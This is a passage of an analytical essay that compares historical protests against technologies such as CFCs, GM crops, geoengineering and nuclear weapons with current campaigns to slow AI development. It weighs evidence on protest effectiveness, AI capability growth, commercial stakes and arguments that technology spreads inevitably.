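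For each case Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest, which here includes open letters and other public advocacy, added to the chance of the outcome:

- **British climate targets in 2019:** 40 to 70
- **Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment:** 30 to 60
- **Europe's moratorium on GM crops:** 30 to 50
- **Reagan's move towards arms control:** 20 to 40, and 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed
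- **Germany's nuclear phase-out:** 10 to 30
- **Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment:** 10 to 30
- **National bans on CFCs:** 5 to 25, and 1 to 10 for stricter international limits from 1990
- **Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons:** 5 to 15
- **Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme:** 1 to 15

The two geoengineering projects, SCoPEx and SPICE, were early steps towards cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, objected to a SCoPEx test flight in northern Sweden that would not have released particles. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harrison gives protest less credit for ending SPICE, because that project's lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent.

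Harrison reports spending only two to four hours on each case, apart from the much longer study of GM crops, and discloses having taken part in AI protests. The first version of the survey measured protest's effect by subtracting the chance of success without protest from 100%, as if protest had made success certain. Harrison changed the definition after a commenter, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that this exaggerates the effect.

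The ranges are too narrow for a few hours' research, but their order is plausible, since protest would probably do more to change a university's plans or a president's language than to produce an arms treaty. The highest estimate, for Britain's pledge to reach net zero emissions by 2050, depends heavily on the date used. Harrison thinks Extinction Rebellion brought the pledge forward by one to three years. If so, protest greatly raised the chance of a pledge in 2019, but perhaps did nothing to raise the chance of one by 2022.

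Selection bias is a bigger problem than the lack of time. Harrison looked for restrained technologies that had also attracted protest, so the survey leaves out protests that achieved nothing. It can therefore show that governments and companies sometimes give up valuable technologies under pressure, but not how often pressure works.

### The Sentience Institute's lessons

Harris (2021), in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, looked for patterns across a different set of movements. Harris used the Sentience Institute's studies of British antislavery, fair trade, and the American campaigns against abortion, against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights, along with other researchers' studies of environmentalism, children's rights and American antislavery. Harris then scored each movement on its success and on how it divided its resources among tactics. With 43 scores and only a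 few movements, some correlations would appear by chance, and Harris treated the correlations only as an aid to thinking.

The cases offer some evidence for favouring institutional tactics, which aim at laws, courts and companies, over persuading people one at a time. Fair trade advertising made the label familiar without changing how most people shopped. But legislatures sometimes passed laws before the public supported them, and politicians' own attitudes mattered more than public opinion.

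Some institutional tactics worked better than others. Movements that put more effort into corporate campaigns tended to succeed less, though companies did concede on products that brought in little of their profit. British supermarkets fit this pattern, since they sold few products with GM ingredients. An AI company's most powerful model is often its main product, so the company has far more reason to resist.

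Harris also warns that small reforms can strengthen what they were meant to weaken. American lawyers drafted a model criminal code partly to challenge the death penalty, and states used it to write new death penalty laws that would survive in court. Lawsuits over prison conditions may have encouraged states to build more prisons. Similarly, the civilian commission that the atomic scientists had fought for went on to make thousands of warheads. But Harris found that small reforms do not prevent larger ones. Governments kept tightening the Montreal Protocol's modest first limits, for example, as the evidence grew. A law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans could lead to stricter rules, or legislators could conclude that they had dealt with the problem.

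Asking for everything at once has its own risks. In 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty laws then in force. The ruling set off a backlash, and four years later the court allowed executions under new laws.

Harris advises new movements to build credibility by winning over respected professionals before they seek mass support. Members of Parliament led the British campaign against the slave trade, and Britain was among the first countries to ban it. The American Anti-Slavery Society recruited the public quickly but won little until it changed its approach. The CFC campaign also fits, since two chemists began it. The protests at Wyhl, which farmers began, and in Kazakhstan, which a poet began, do not fit. AI campaigners have mostly followed Harris's order. Experts signed letters in 2023, and unions joined in 2026.

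Harris and Harrison disagree about publicity. Harris found weak evidence that laws are harder to pass when an issue gets a lot of attention, and suggests that advocates should sometimes go straight to decision-makers. Harrison thinks that public campaigns help experts inside government, as they did in the CFC case. They may disagree because they had different causes in mind. Harris was mainly advising people who campaign to end animal farming. Most voters would reject those campaigners' demands, so they benefit from less attention. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so attention is less risky for AI campaigners, unless they want something much less popular than general caution.

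### Speed

AI is changing much faster than the other technologies did. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the time horizon of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. There are 12 / 3.6, or about 3.3, doublings in a year, so the yearly increase is

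2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

The best public models can now complete tasks that would take a person about 27 hours. If the trend held, that length would grow tenfold a year, to about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) by November 2027 and about 2,700 hours (well over a year of full-time work) by November 2028. The campaign against CFCs took four years to win its first law. Over four years, task lengths would grow ten-thousandfold, though nobody can say what that would mean in practice.

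The growth rate seems fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by up to 10%, the yearly increase would be between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve them.

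A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Benchmarks may also overstate AI's abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If task lengths grew tenfold each year, a constant 33-fold gap would mean that AI's performance on real work lagged the benchmarks by only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing,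 which would give campaigners more time. Even if task lengths only doubled each year, they would grow 16-fold in four years, so a law that set a fixed limit on capability could be out of date before it took effect.

### Commercial and military value

AI combines commercial and military value to a greater degree than any other technology in the table. GM crops had little military use, and governments built nuclear weapons for security rather than profit.

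In a 2023 survey, Harrison valued OpenAI at about $30 billion and Anthropic at about $5 billion, compared with roughly $1 trillion for the largest oil companies combined, and concluded that the AI companies had much less to lobby with. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 valued it at 300 times Harrison's figure, and at more than those oil companies combined. Mikhail Samin had objected in a 2023 reply to the survey that none of its cases involved companies able to spend tens of billions on lobbying. Harrison answered that the German government's 2010 decision to keep reactors open was worth about €73 billion to their owners, who lost anyway. The AI industry has not always won with its money either, since groups that favoured safety rules or opposed the companies outspent its super PACs in 2026.

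The military comparison is less encouraging. Sweden gave up a nuclear weapons programme that was close to producing a bomb in the 1960s, after its leaders came to think that a few bombs would deter little and could draw the country into a war. American and Chinese leaders do not think of AI in that way. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

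The CFC treaty's limits were worthwhile for the United States even if no other country adopted them, an advantage that AI agreements may lack. According to figures that Harrison cites, applying the limits alone would have cost the country $21 billion and gained it about $3.5 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. A country that paused AI alone would bear all the losses from the pause, while its rivals could still build a system that endangered everyone. Each government would have a reason to stop alone if it believed that any country's advanced AI was likely to kill that country's people first, but governments do not behave as if they believe this.

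In these cases, universities gave in to protest more easily than companies, as Harvard did over geoengineering. Harrison says universities still dominated AI research in the 2010s and suggests that this might have been the best time to protest against AI.

### Visible harm and who benefits

People had used most of these technologies for years before anyone restricted them. CFCs were in millions of spray cans when Molina and Rowland published their warning, but governments could still limit the damage. Michael Dello, another commenter on Harrison's survey, pointed out that once companies start using AI as capable as people at most tasks, it might be too late to stop. Harrison agreed that geoengineering was a closer match in this respect, because campaigners stopped the experiments before anyone had tried the technology on a large scale. But hardly anyone stood to make money from those experiments.

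Opponents of GM crops campaigned before any harm was visible. Instruments can also reveal damage that people have not yet felt, as they did with the loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. AI researchers can also test models for dangerous abilities, but a test showing that a model could help to make a weapon is weaker evidence than a measured loss of ozone, because it shows only what might happen. The company can reply that its safeguards will prevent it. Ulrik Horn, who has studied warning events in biosecurity, suggested to Harrison that a disease engineered with AI's help could alert people to the dangers of both AI and engineered diseases. Such a disease could do great harm, and nobody can count on a first disaster being small enough to learn from.

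The cases also differ in who benefits. Suffragists wanted the vote for themselves, and Kazakh families lived near the test site. A lower chance of catastrophe from AI benefits everyone, but each person's benefit is so small and hard to see that few will campaign for it, while people who use AI at work can see what they would lose in a pause. Residents who do not want a data centre next door have a much more immediate reason to act, which helps to explain why they win local votes while protests about extinction risk attract two dozen people.

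### Do general-purpose technologies always spread?

If powerful technologies always spread, these comparisons matter much less. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI model development, argued that they do in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. He focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread through the whole economy and lead to many other inventions. According to Next Big Idea Club's *The Coming Wave*, such technologies begin with a few precarious experiments, then become cheaper and better until they are part of ordinary life. Their inventors cannot control what follows. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, Suleyman (2025) writes that the makers of the atomic bomb could no more prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford could prevent car accidents.

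Suleyman describes several attempts to resist new technology. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan's rulers shut out most of the world for almost 300 years, and China refused British manufactures. Suleyman writes that "none of it worked", because each eventually had to adopt what it had kept out. He regards nuclear weapons as a partial exception, since they are extremely hard to build. He wrote that "saying no, perhaps even just slowing down" is not an option for AI.

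Harrison replies that a technology can be delayed for a long time even if it eventually spreads. Printing reached the Ottoman Empire almost three centuries after Gutenberg. Even a short delay could be vital if it gave people time to make AI safe. Harrison also thinks Suleyman chose the wrong comparison, for the same reasons that make electricity a poor guide. A review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology makes a related objection, that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic.

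Harrison is right that the long-run pattern does not rule out a delay, but Suleyman's examples suggest that it is risky for one country to delay alone. Japan and China held out until stronger foreign powers forced them to open, and both suffered badly for having fallen behind. Harrison accepts that military and economic competition probably ensures that someone builds any technology that gives a large strategic advantage. A delay is therefore much more useful if the main rivals share it.

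The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. The number of people working full-time on AI safety grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. If that rate continued, a one-year delay would mean about 40% more people working on safety when AI reached any given level. The delay would do less good if companies spent the year stockpiling chips and then caught up quickly. It would also postpone any benefits of AI, such as new medical treatments.

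Suleyman's position was never quite as absolute as the passage about saying no suggests, since the same book recommends controlling the supply of advanced chips to buy time. The heads of several AI companies backed slower development in September 2026, according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Holmes reports similar calls from the leaders of Microsoft, where Suleyman works, and subtle disagreement from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman now want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. None of this is a slowdown yet, but it is hard to maintain that slowing down is impossible when the people who would have to do it are asking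 for it.

### The record of movements for the far future

Another objection concerns effective altruists' reasons for working on technology risk. The blogger Cold Button Issues accepts that future people matter but argues in *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* that movements to help them have mostly failed or done harm.

Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for 200 years. The two funds reached about $5 million and $2 million, most of which went to a private college, and the gift mattered far less than almost anything else he did. Charitable foundations designed to last forever can drift from their founders' aims, as the Ford Foundation did within a few decades. Communists accepted bloodshed for the sake of a future classless society and, by the blogger's estimate, may have killed nearly 100 million people. Only religions have shaped the distant future on purpose,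 and they offered believers a community and an afterlife, which effective altruism does not.

The blogger Cold Button Issues compares longtermism to hedonism, arguing that people who pursue pleasure directly tend not to find it, and that those who did most for later generations were likewise usually trying to help their contemporaries, or at most their grandchildren. The blogger still favours work on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, but would justify it by the danger to people alive now and the next few generations.

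Several readers disputed the record. One noted that supporters of very long-lived foundations already expect more than 90% of them to achieve almost nothing, and count on a rare large success to make up for the rest. Another answered that start-up companies have produced such successes, while perpetual foundations have not yet. A third listed efforts that were partly for posterity and turned out well, including the US Constitution, the abolition of slavery and limits on nuclear testing, which President Kennedy defended by appealing to "the right of future generations to a healthy existence". The same reader pointed out that neither list is a representative sample, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

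That last point refutes the claim about a base rate, but the blogger is probably right about motives. Most of the movements in the table above sought to help people already alive, with any effects on later generations an added benefit. Campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a few years can also appeal to the interests of people alive today, without having to persuade anyone that people born in a million years count equally.

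Long-term charities are also hard to hold accountable. The blogger observes that people with malaria can complain if a malaria charity fails, but people in the distant future can't complain to a charity working for them now. Short-term forecasts can also lead to serious harm. The population campaigners of the 1960s expected mass famine within ten years, and many of them supported forced sterilisation as a result. Like the communists, they were willing to make other people suffer terribly because of a forecast. A pause in AI development would also burden people because of a forecast, but a government could lift it if the forecast proved wrong.
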